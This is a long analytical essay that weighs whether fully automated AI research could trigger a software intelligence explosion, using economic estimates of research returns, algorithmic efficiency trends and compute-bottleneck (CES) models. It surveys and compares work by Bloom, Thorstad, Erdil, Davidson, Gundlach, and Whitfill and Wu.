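The best-known evidence against runaway growth comes from other industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, compared research effort with results in several fields. For the US economy, it measured results by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Erdil and colleagues report that this productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%. Productivity growth divided by research growth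 is 0.27, and Bloom's own method gives about 0.32. With λ = 1 and r = 0.32, each doubling in a fully automated loop would take more than four times as long as the one before.

The philosopher David Thorstad gives further examples in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept doubling chip capacity every two years only by spending far more on research. Thorstad argues that improving AI is unlikely to be an exception.

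But falling research productivity shows only that β is above zero, and the loop accelerates as long as β is below λ. If semiconductor capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period. Research became eighteen times less productive, so keeping up this pace took about eighteen times the effort, or a little over four doublings. So r is about 5. Forethought cites similar estimates by Davidson of about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. These estimates are probably somewhat too high, since factory experience and economies of scale also made chips cheaper. Even so, returns to research are well above 1 in one of Thorstad's main examples of declining productivity.

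Estimates of r for the whole economy are below one, but Erdil and colleagues found the evidence statistically weak. They fitted the Jones model with random variation to the same data and got r = 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056 if they assumed that research effort helps at all. The data barely supported that assumption, though there may be other good reasons to believe it. Effort and productivity rose so closely together that 67 annual observations carried about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones. In 6 of 100 simulated repetitions, the fit implied that more research slows productivity growth.

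### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for five kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its rating gains between 2013 and 2024 into savings in computing power, counting about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests run per day on the project's shared testing platform.

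They had only an average rate of progress for the other four. They measured effort by the number of people who published papers in the field. They began with possible values for r from 0.03 to 37, with a median of 1, and narrowed this range using the growth in effort and efficiency.

The table compares the simple ratio of growth rates with the fitted estimates. For Stockfish and the US economy, the 90% ranges are approximations based on the standard errors.

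| Field | Years | Ratio of growth rates | Fitted r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 2015–2019 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | 1997–2018 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
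| US productivity | 1948–2014 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.16–0.34 |

Only the range for logic solvers lies entirely above 1, and only the range for US productivity lies entirely below it. For computer vision and reinforcement learning, which are closest to modern AI, the fitted distributions each put more than 75% of the probability above 1, but a value below 1 remains possible.

The result for logic solvers is less certain than its range suggests because Erdil and colleagues did not measure average progress directly. They inferred it from a finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware and from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

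The simple ratio can be very misleading, as it is for Stockfish. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The ratio is accurate only if growth is steady. With the fitted exponents (β = 0.476 and λ = 0.392), a growth rate of 55% would fall by about a sixth each year, because testing effort was not rising fast enough to sustain it. Much of the progress came in an early burst, which inflated the ratio. Ratios for AI research could be too high for the same reason, since the field is young.

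Even if we knew r precisely, the speed of the loop would be uncertain, because it also depends on λ. In computer vision, the 90% range for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0. If r is 1.44, each doubling takes 6% less time than the one before when λ is 0.29, and 72% less when λ is 6.0.

### Why the estimates fall on both sides of one

Research effort is hard to count. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow measure, such as the number of people working on leading chess programs, often grows much faster than a broad one, such as the number working on any game-playing software, because it starts from a smaller base. Faster growth in measured effort lowers the estimate of r. A count of papers in one field also misses ideas from others. Language models, for example, use residual connections, shortcuts between layers of a neural network that became standard in computer vision. A count of staff and chips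 at AI companies misses academic research, which those companies use constantly.

Counts of authors also leave out the compute that researchers use for experiments. If this compute grew faster than the number of authors, total research effort did too, and the true r is lower than the estimate.

Efficiency is just as hard to reduce to one number. A new method may save much more compute on one task than on another, or more in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues use r = 1 in their calibration, with both efficiency and research effort tripling every year. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise r to 2.1 if research effort still tripled.

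Another problem with the computer vision estimates is that they measure how much compute it takes to train a model. The simplest version of the loop depends on how much compute it takes to run a finished model, because that affects how many AI researchers a company can run. Forethought argues that training and running efficiency usually improve together. In image recognition, OpenAI found that efficiency doubled every 16 months for training and every 15 months for running the models. Companies can also use more efficient training to build larger and more capable models, which may help research more than running extra copies of an existing model.

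Forethought puts r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4, higher than the estimate from computer vision alone, partly because training efficiency doesn't count improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning or better tools. Anthropic informally estimated that these improvements were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, about the same as the gains from better training algorithms. The two gains multiply, so their growth rates add, and counting both roughly doubles r. Forethought suggests that new capabilities might double it again, but has much less evidence for this.

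The range of 1 to 4 comes from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year. For a loop with fixed hardware, Forethought lowers it to about 0.5 to 2. The threshold of one is well inside this lower range, so the historical data cannot show whether returns in the software loop would be above or below it.

It is also unclear whether the Jones model is the right one. Forethought defends the model's basic pattern, in which each doubling of cumulative research brings a fixed number of doublings in performance. This pattern is plausible if researchers find the easy ideas first and each idea improves software by some percentage. Similarly, in many industries, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This has held for decades for solar panels and transistors. But that evidence is about production rather than research, and Eth and Davidson list the model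 among the assumptions that could overturn their analysis if wrong.

The model is least trustworthy for very sudden changes. If λ is 0.6 and a company increases its research effort a million-fold overnight, progress in the model immediately becomes about 4,000 times as fast. This is implausible because researchers must wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Bloom's data cover a workforce that grew by about 5% a year, so they are weak evidence about one that doubles every few weeks. The formula for r may still give the right long-run direction, but the short doubling times that follow from it need separate evidence.

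### Can the growth last?

Thorstad's broader objection is that accelerating growth is seldom sustained, and he too cites the failed forecast of an infinite world population in 2026. He therefore thinks defenders of the singularity hypothesis must show that AI progress would keep accelerating while intelligence grows by several orders of magnitude, and that showing it is accelerating now is not enough. Since such growth would be extraordinary, he asks for correspondingly strong evidence.

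He uses a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to illustrate how much they assume. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. In the Jones model with λ = 1, a path like this requires r to stay at about 4.5, which is above the top of Forethought's range even before the reduction for fixed hardware.

Thorstad makes a similar criticism of an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. According to *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, Chalmers reasons that a small advantage in design ability can have very large results. His example is Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person but whose work led to the computer. Thorstad replies that a single, local observation cannot support a claim about sustained growth.

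The estimates of r are based on much more than one observation. Between 2012 and 2022, efficiency in computer vision doubled about 13 times, or roughly 10,000-fold, so growth in this field continued across several orders of magnitude. However, human research effort was also growing very quickly, and Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate for the whole period. If r fell from 2 to 1 during those years, they could not have detected it from that average. Thorstad's objection therefore still applies to any forecast that holds r constant.

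Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall, because a fixed stock of chips can support only so much capability. But they see no reason for this limit to be just above the level at which AI can first do all AI research. Humans were the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, but that does not make them the most intelligent animals possible. This argument counters the claim that progress must stop near the human level. However, r could still fall below 1 beyond that level, because ideas can become too hard to find long before software reaches a physical limit.

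*Rebooting the singularity* offers a different defence, separating a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. The weak version is much easier to defend and, the paper argues, nearly as worrying for AI safety. The paper also presents evidence from machine learning for the stronger growth assumptions, including the figures from Erdil and colleagues. The co-author prefers the simple ratios to the fitted estimates because they depend less on the choice of statistical model. Erdil and colleagues recommend the fitted estimates because the ratios rely on the same basic model and also assume steady growth. The choice barely affects r for computer vision (1.45 or 1.44), but changes it from 1.51 to 1.08 for linear programming.

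Progress can also be very fast when r is below 1. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows from the start. Software would still become about 30 times as efficient in ten months, without any new chips. Diminishing returns make such a burst temporary, but its size depends on how fast research is going when AI takes over the work, which r does not measure.

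## Training methods: how fast efficiency improves and whether it depends on scale

Estimates of the returns to research depend on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers infer it by estimating how much of the growth in capability came from extra training compute and attributing the rest to better methods. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists calculate total factor productivity. Both estimates are residuals, so they include everything the measured inputs don't explain.

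### Efficiency as a residual

Suppose the best AI models gain 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in a year. With unchanged methods, companies would need about ten times as much training compute to achieve that gain. If they actually used four times as much, better methods account for the remaining factor of 2.5; if they used only twice as much, better methods account for a factor of 5. Any error in the compute figures therefore changes the estimate of algorithmic progress, and Cunningham and colleagues say public data on training compute since 2024 is scarce.

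In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes two ways to calculate how fast training efficiency improves. One tracks how much compute models need to reach a given level of capability. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho calculates that methods improved by a factor of 2 to 5 per year between the two. With so few models to compare, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 240-million-fold in a year (5^12).

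The other way is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and date. Ho did this in earlier work, assuming that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. That assumption is false, and if companies with more compute also have better methods, the fit counts some of the gains from methods as gains from compute. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that such errors could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of Ho's estimate.

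Both approaches count as algorithmic progress some things that few people would call algorithms, such as better data and distillation. Ho thinks better data accounts for most of the gains. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3% of the compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but a company still has to train the larger model first.

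Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, is another large part of the residual. It follows pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen), but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. If these are ECI points, as their size suggests, the difference corresponds to about 30 times as much effective compute. Some of that increase came from extra compute for reinforcement learning, but outsiders can't tell how much.

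### Estimates from three to ten times a year

The oldest of the three main estimates is from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss fell by a factor of about 3 per year for language models from 2012 to 2023. The other two estimates are from the 2025 paper behind the ECI and from Ho's essay.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
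|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | Pretraining |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | 2 to 50 | Mostly pretraining |
| Anson Ho (February 2026) | 10 times | 2 to 50 | All training, including reinforcement learning |

The estimates cover different stages of training and use different methods, so the increase from 3 to 10 does not show that progress is accelerating. The 2025 paper alone gives 6, 10 or 20 times a year, depending on the method. The ranges aren't comparable either. The first is a 95% confidence interval that Epoch AI recalculated with newer data, the second covers intervals for several families of models, and the third is Ho's own 80% range for what he calls his best guess. He considers a several-fold improvement in efficiency each year well supported, but doesn't trust any particular number.

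People inside AI companies have better information about compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. If those estimates were increasingly too high, they overstated compute growth, and the true residual is larger than outsiders calculated. However, Kaplan gives no annual rate, and the largest models may have used more than 10^26 operations. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

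According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish expects that capability could grow faster as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not become much larger.

The historical rates may also be out of date. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same code from the company's codebase. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of pretraining loss, fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Without knowing how much compute went into each model, we cannot tell how much of the change came from better methods.

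### Why the falling price of AI is a different quantity

The price of AI has fallen faster than most of these efficiency estimates suggest. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question, or 750 times less.

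The price of using a model reflects the cost of running it, while algorithmic efficiency concerns the compute needed to train it. Price also depends on chip costs, profit margins and how much text the model writes before it answers.

Training efficiency and price can even move in opposite directions. A formula from the Chinchilla study, which DeepMind published in 2022, shows how:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

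Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The compute for each token that the finished model writes is proportional to the number of parameters alone. Suppose a company starts with the combination of parameters and training tokens that reaches a given loss with the least training compute. It can then halve the number of parameters and keep the same loss by training on 2.4 times as much data. Training takes 21% more compute, but each token the model writes takes half as much. The price per token can therefore fall by half without any new discovery.

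Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the change to such models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but at a much higher cost per answer.

Running costs affect the software loop, but cheaper chips and lower profit margins do not make software more efficient. Researchers therefore cannot use the 13-fold figure in place of the growth rate of efficiency when they estimate the returns to research.

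### Which inventions brought the gains

According to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, algorithms for language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced this gain by running ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system to see how much it contributes.

The researchers started with a small, modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They replaced its components with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the activation function (which determines how an artificial neuron responds to its inputs), the way the network represents word order, the normalisation that keeps numbers inside the network in a usable range, and the optimiser that adjusts the parameters. Most of the modern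 components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2, and changing how the size of the optimiser's adjustments varied during training made almost no difference.

Gains from separate inventions also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared their Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. If the separate gains had multiplied, the Transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but in the combined test it was only 7.9 times.

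Estimates for some inventions that were too difficult to test in this way come from other studies. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, contributed a factor of about 2, better data at most 3, and better ways of dividing text into tokens about 1.6. Combined with the inventions that were tested, the total is about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

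### Gains that grow with compute

Their proposed explanation is that some inventions help much more in large training runs than in small ones. To test this, they trained Transformers and LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The remaining loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM.

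The small difference between the exponents, 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, has a large effect. Halving the remaining loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a Transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. If a Transformer uses X operations, an LSTM needs an amount proportional to X^(0.093/0.067), or X^1.39, to match it. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as X^0.39, or by a factor of 2.4 each time its compute grows tenfold. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4. At a remaining loss of 2.5, which takes much more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much.

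Some other inventions barely changed the scaling exponent. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements made to Transformers since 2017, the exponent moved only from −0.093 to −0.089. Changing the optimiser also had little effect.

Another invention that depended on scale was a better way of dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. With 100 times as much compute, their rule calls for a model about 29 times as large but only 3.5 times as much data. The Chinchilla study found that both should grow about equally, so each would increase roughly tenfold. The two rules produce similar performance in small training runs but different performance in large ones.

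Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the typical size of a notable training run in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| Inventions that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The total equals a gain of about 2.1 times a year and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The two changes that depend on compute account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, progress over the same period might have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

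The total is very uncertain because the LSTM experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude below the scale of the extrapolation. If the true difference between the exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the extrapolation starts from the measured loss at 10^16 operations. Few researchers have tried to tune large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. It provides good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows within the tested range, but much weaker evidence about how far that growth continues.

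### Measured progress without new inventions

If efficiency gains grow with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method serves as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that keeps training the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer, with more compute each time. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, although the developer has invented nothing, but the growth rate is zero when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer, because the models are always twice as efficient as that.

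This affects the software loop because the loop holds compute fixed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two simple equations, in which C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

In the second equation, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Suppose training compute is fixed at 100 units:

| A | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
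|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The first equation allows unlimited gains from software, but the second caps capability at T², or 10,000, however good the algorithms become. Once A passes T, a further 1% of efficiency adds nothing to capability, so the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency falls from 1 to zero. The loop then stops accelerating even if r is very high.

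Past data can hide this limit. Suppose A is already larger than T and companies quadruple T every year. Capability then grows 16-fold a year, but all the growth comes from compute and would end as soon as T stopped rising. An analyst who uses the first equation divides 16 by the fourfold growth in T and wrongly concludes that algorithms are becoming four times as efficient each year.

### How large the correction is

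The second equation is deliberately extreme. Ho points out that capability improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is an easier explanation for this than methods that depend on scale. Kaplan's figures also suggest that companies can advance the frontier without very large training runs. Some of the residual would therefore probably remain if training compute were fixed.

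In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that dependence on scale inflates estimates of r, but thinks the effect is probably small because AI companies likely compare their methods with recent ones rather than with LSTMs. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the company measures an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times.

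For the software loop, the company should instead test the new methods with the 2025 amount of compute. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the resulting smaller model, the efficiency gain is 2.5-fold. This lowers the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore r, by about 24%.

Even a correction of this size could matter, since it would reduce an r of 1.4 to about 1.07. The correction is much larger for estimates that cover a long period of growing compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that progress from 2012 to 2023 was 20-fold in small runs and 3,360-fold in large ones, the growth rate was 63% lower in small runs. AI companies could settle the question by publishing how well their new methods work at the previous year's scale, as Davidson asks.

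Ho weighs this correction against the higher r that his faster estimate of progress implies. He now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, but does not rule it out.

### Would researchers find different methods with fixed compute?

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern. Companies expected to have much more compute each year, so they looked for methods that would work well in larger training runs. They had little reason to look for methods that required more compute than they would ever have, and no way to test them. With a fixed amount of compute, researchers or AI systems might focus on getting more from smaller runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists use the term *directed technical change* when users' needs influence which technologies people develop.

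The 700-fold improvement in training a model to match GPT-2 gives this idea some support. It amounts to a factor of about 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2026, for a model that is tiny by current standards. So efficiency can keep improving quickly at a fixed, modest level of capability. But the people who did this could borrow ideas from research on much larger models, and borrowing would be harder if all training compute stopped growing.

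Fixed compute could also make good methods harder to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some inventions may reduce performance in small runs and help only in large ones. Researchers who can run only small tests would reject them. Better AI researchers might learn to predict which methods will work at scale, but they would still need some large experiments to check those predictions.

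## Whether fixed computing power for experiments stops the loop

The software loop adds AI researchers but no chips for testing their ideas. This leads to the compute bottleneck objection:

1. Progress in AI software needs both research labour and experiment compute.
2. The two are complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other.
3. Automating research multiplies the labour but adds no experiment compute.
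4. The pace of progress therefore approaches a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI research needs both good researchers and compute. The debate is about how far good researchers can make up for missing compute, and whether better software lets the same chips run more experiments.

### The CES formula and its ceilings

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, puts the objection into a formula that economists use for production:

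Y = [α × K^ρ + (1−α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and α is the weight of compute. The substitution parameter ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α). If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, Y comes to depend only on the scarcer input.

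Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), instead of ρ. It is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. The formula is called CES, for constant elasticity of substitution, because it keeps σ constant. Complements have a σ below 1.

Suppose both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, and only labour grows. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so the pace can never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2, that limit is 2^5, or 32.

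| Research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
| 100 times | 10 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 109 | 24 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

The row for 1,000 times is probably the most relevant to the first stage of full automation. Leading AI developers now employ thousands of researchers, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one such developer's compute could support an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top researchers.

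According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speed-up from unlimited labour to between about 2 and 100 times. Critics at Epoch AI used a figure for US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If that applied to AI research, unlimited labour would speed up progress less than sixfold.

### A ceiling still leaves room for a burst

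If research effort has an upper limit and ideas keep getting harder to find, the growth rate of efficiency must eventually fall. Efficiency can keep rising, but it cannot become infinite in a finite time.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for explosive growth at fixed compute in each case. In terms of r, the returns to research, the conditions are:

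- If ρ is positive, r must exceed 1, as in the basic software loop.
- If ρ is 0, r × (1−α) must exceed 1. With equal weights, r must exceed 2. If labour has a weight of one third, r must exceed 3.
- If ρ is negative, ideas must get easier to find as efficiency rises. Human researchers alone could then produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The estimate of r for computer vision, about 1.44, satisfies only the condition for a positive ρ.

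A negative ρ still allows temporary acceleration if r is large enough. Suppose r is 3, ρ is −0.2 and the weights are equal. At first, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to research effort, so the loop accelerates because 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is above 1. This elasticity falls as labour grows. Once there is 32 times as much labour, 1% more adds only a third of a percent, so the product is 1, and progress slows down after that.

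The sudden arrival of AI labour can matter more than this acceleration. Suppose efficiency was tripling every year before full automation multiplied research labour by 1,000, with r still at 3, λ = 1 and β = 1/3. If ρ is −0.2, progress immediately becomes about ten times as fast. It then slows, but efficiency still rises 1,000-fold in a little over 15 months, compared with 6.3 years at the old pace. If ρ is −1, the pace only doubles at first, and the same gain takes about 12 years because ideas become harder to find. A negative ρ rules out an explosion in both cases, but whether there is a dramatic burst depends on how negative it is.

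### How companies divide their research compute

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that disclosed their research budgets when they went public:

| Company | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
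| MiniMax (late 2024 to autumn 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The estimates for final runs are rough. Denain and Wu started from the number of operations used to train each released model, then made assumptions about chip prices and how busy the chips were. Leaving out the Hailuo family of models lowers the share for MiniMax to about 12%. The rest of the money covered synthetic data and models that the companies never released, as well as tests of new ideas. Experiments account for a smaller share of operations than of spending, because chips stand idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

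A company with a fixed stock of chips would gain little by moving compute from final runs to experiments. If OpenAI had cancelled every final run in 2024, its budget for other research would have risen by only about 11%.

AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. OpenAI did not say how large the share had become. Many models of the software loop leave out this trade-off. Tadepalli, for example, considers only when AI labour can replace human labour and leaves the division of compute between uses to later research.

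Heavy spending on experiments shows that companies value them, but not that labour is a poor substitute. To measure substitution, researchers need to see how companies change their mix of labour and experiments when the relative prices change.

### One dataset and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to do this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company gets its research done at the lowest possible cost. Under that assumption, a company should use more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, and the size of the change gives σ. They estimated σ in two ways, each with 27 yearly observations.

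In the compute model, the inputs are labour and research compute, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That makes them strong substitutes, so fixed research compute would not put a ceiling on progress.

In the frontier-experiments model, the inputs are labour and the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would not speed up progress.

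The answers differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so quickly that an experiment near the frontier became more expensive. Companies shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if it were a substitute for labour. They also spent a growing share on near-frontier experiments despite the higher price, as they would if these were a complement to labour.

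Whitfill and Wu report that the contrast survives several checks, but one check weakens it. With a different calculation of compute prices, σ in the compute model falls to 0.89, so labour and compute are weak complements. With equal weights, the ceiling would be about 325 times the current pace. The standard error of 0.10 is too large to rule out a σ slightly above 1, in which case there would be no ceiling.

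The data on research compute are a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures, so they assumed that every company's research compute was one third of its training compute in every year. They took this ratio from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final runs. The two sources may define training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but the ratio probably changes over time. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to grow from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

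The assumption affects the frontier-experiments model most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments never changes. Since the regression also controls for training compute, research compute drops out. The estimate then reflects only how headcount varied with relative prices among observations with similar training compute. This is informative about substitution only if the number of frontier experiments really was constant. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if it was not.

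A different weakness of the compute model is that it ignores better algorithms, which also make experiments cheaper. In a later online discussion, Whitfill re-estimated the model assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months. Such a correction makes effective compute per employee grow faster and its price fall faster by the same amount, which moves σ towards 1. For example, if efficiency improved by 1% for every 1% change in the original relative price, an estimate of 2.58 would become (2.58 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 1.79.

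Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. The study shows that the debate has been hard to settle because the answer depends on whether researchers need more compute in general or a certain number of experiments near the frontier.

### Davidson's case for a weaker bottleneck

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a ρ closer to zero in AI research than in manufacturing. One is that economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. In the CES table, doubling labour raises the pace by 41% if ρ is 0 and by 38% if ρ is −0.4, a difference that could easily be missed in real data. Yet the pace has no ceiling in the first case, while in the second it can't exceed 5.7 times its starting level. This is a good reason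 to distrust the manufacturing estimates, but the true ceiling could be lower or higher than they imply.

Davidson also notes that estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods. A factory that suddenly has twice as many workers can't use them well at first, but over time its managers can find methods that need more labour and less machinery. He thinks AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could also choose the route to better AI that needs the least compute, such as building better tools around an existing model. However, finding out which new methods work may itself take experiments, and the routes that need little compute may offer only limited gains.

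**More experiments from the same chips.** Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, as Davidson points out. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given capability, as well as run twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then grow in proportion to efficiency, A:

research effort = F(A × K, A × L) = A × F(K, L)

Here F is the CES formula, and K and L are now the starting amounts of experiment compute and AI labour. The second step is valid because doubling both inputs doubles the output. Research effort therefore rises in proportion to efficiency for any value of ρ, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1.

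Efficiency gains remove the bottleneck only if the compute needed for experiments falls as quickly as the compute needed to run AI researchers. If each doubling of A, the efficiency of running AI researchers, makes experiments only about 1.4 times as efficient, and researchers and experiments are complements, then research effort eventually grows only with the square root of A, and r must exceed 2 for the loop to run away.

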